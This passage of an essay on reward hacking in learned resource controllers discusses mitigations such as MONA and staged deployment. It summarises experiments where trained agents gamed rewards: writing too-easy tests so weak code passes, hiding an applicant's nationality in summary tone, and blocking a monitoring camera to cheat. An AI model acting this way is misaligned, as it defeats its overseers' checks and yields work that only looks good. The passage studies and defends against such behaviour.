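Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) are more pessimistic in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They compared a safe starting policy, a policy that games the reward and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the true-reward policy highest. In their tomato world, such a weight existed in 0% to 30% of training runs, depending on the version of the test. This suggests that a penalty strong enough to prevent gaming often rules out the best policy as well. The result is consistent with the 9.17 in the table, because an intermediate policy can still improve on the base policy.

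Opryshko and colleagues propose predicting how each experience would change the policy during training, and discarding the experience if the change looks harmful by the controller's current standards. Their method nearly matched training on the true reward, although training took up to about four times as long in their robotics tests. In the tomato world, however, it worked only with a model that tracked which plants were really watered, and few managers of a slow stock have an equivalent model.

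Any penalty of this kind also depends on which variables define a state. If an irrigation controller's records leave out the water table, draining the aquifer doesn't look unusual, so it incurs no penalty.

### Rewarding an expert's forecast

A controller has little reason to sacrifice the distant future for a payoff next year if training never counts next year's reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this short-sighted training with long-sighted human judgement. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the controller receives

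reward = immediate result + overseer's forecast of the action's later value

The overseer forecasts how useful an action will be without observing its results, and training ignores rewards from all later steps. The controller can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and then wrote poor code. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests.

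In another, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. Training with MONA didn't, and the model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality.

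The last setting was a grid world in which a controller is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarises the published results for a neural network. After ordinary training, it cheated in 91.5% of runs. With MONA, it cheated in none and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

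MONA can't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as a single quota that empties the bay. It also fails if the forecasts depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the actual decision of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden nationality came back. Agronomists could easily make the same mistake, because they would naturally make forecasts with a crop simulator. If they let the controller run the simulated field until harvest and use the result as their forecast, MONA becomes much like ordinary training in that simulator.

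The drawback is that the controller won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because people could usually notice reward hacking and correct it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fishery where the damage takes a decade to show.

### Can experts forecast well enough?

None of these experiments involved a farm or a fishery. In the bay, the overseer would have to judge the value of leaving a fish in the water. A fish left there is worth more than one in the net when the stock is below 500 tonnes, because it adds to the next year's growth, and less when the stock is above that level. A controller trained on accurate forecasts would therefore catch only the excess over 500 tonnes, which fisheries scientists already know as the constant-escapement rule. MONA would make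 the controller safe here, but no better at managing the fishery than its overseers.

The accuracy of the forecasts would also be limited by the accuracy of the overseer's stock estimate, and past assessments have often been much too high for collapsed stocks. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA could tolerate noisy forecasts if training used a horizon of a few steps. However, the noise they added was random, and random errors are less dangerous than consistent overoptimism about depleted stocks.

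Agronomists may do better, at least for yield. In the main Dutch wheat test, a fixed schedule taken from field experiments came within about 1% of the yield of an optimiser given the whole season's weather in advance. On sandy soil the schedule again nearly matched the optimiser's yield, but it lost 101 kg/ha of nitrogen, compared with 59 for the optimiser. People who know how to grow a good crop may therefore still misjudge the effects on the soil.

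Experts also can't judge every action in training. The wheat controllers trained for three million weekly steps, so designers would need a model that imitates the experts' forecasts. Heath tried learned approval in the camera world, and the best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work. Too little training may explain both the low score and the absence of cheating.

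### Staged release and fallback rules

Designers can also limit damage by starting small. The possible damage before a measurement is roughly

area · damage per hectare per year · years until the measurement

The controller that mined the soil in the Dutch tests removed about 11 kg/ha more nitrogen each year than the field received. Over ten years, that would add up to 550 tonnes of nitrogen on 500 ten-hectare fields, or 27.5 tonnes on 25 such fields. The trial fields should cover the range of local soils, since a controller can do well on loam and badly on sand.

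The cost of waiting is the benefit lost on the other fields. In the five-year maize simulations, the learned policy trained on single seasons earned at least $170 per hectare a year more than the fixed schedules. If a real controller did as well, keeping it off 475 fields would cost about $800,000 a year.

Staging works poorly for a resource that everyone shares. An agency can try a quota rule in a few separate lakes, but not on a small part of one fish stock. Staging is even harder with aquifers. If one farm in a hundred pumps 20% more water, total pumping rises by only 0.2%, and the harm becomes visible only after most farms have adopted the controller.

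A new controller should also start with decisions that people can reverse before the damage becomes serious. It might first choose when to apply a fixed amount of nitrogen, because a dose withheld in April can still be applied in May. It could choose the total amount after several years of soil tests. Actions that add salt to the soil or push a fish stock towards the point where it can't breed should come last, if at all. Farquhar and colleagues note that restricting a system to low-risk actions works only if people understand its environment well enough to identify them.

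Finally, a limit should expire if the measurement doesn't arrive. Suppose the agency in the bay sets a five-year limit of 143 tonnes and then has no money for the survey. If the limit stays in place, the stock falls to 258 tonnes by year ten. If the quota automatically drops to 110 tonnes after year five, the stock recovers to 466 tonnes, and the boats catch 165 tonnes less over those second five years. Fisheries that use tested quota rules already agree in advance on the exceptional circumstances in which they will suspend them, and a missed survey is easy to detect.

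Switching the controller off is not always safe. In the 2018 greenhouse competition, one team lost its connection, which left its plants short of water for days. A greenhouse or irrigation system needs a simple backup rule that keeps the crop alive and runs on equipment the main controller can't alter.

### Who answers for a collapse

Chapman and colleagues ask who would be responsible if a fish stock collapsed after managers followed a learned policy. To prove negligence, a claimant would have to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. This is already difficult in environmental cases, such as lawsuits against oil companies over climate change. It is harder when the policy is a neural network, because nobody can easily explain the quotas it produces.

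More people also share responsibility. Chapman and colleagues argue that whoever builds the system gains power over policy by choosing its states, actions and reward, even if elected officials still make the final decisions. After a collapse, the developer could blame the agency for approving the quotas, and the agency could blame the developer for the model. The fish in the bay run out in year twelve, when many of the people involved may have left their jobs.

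A written limit would make some of this easier to settle. It could record who chose the 400-tonne minimum, which growth rates they considered, when the next survey was due and who had to pay for it. If the agency then skipped the survey and left the quota at 143 tonnes, its own calculations would show that the decline was foreseeable.
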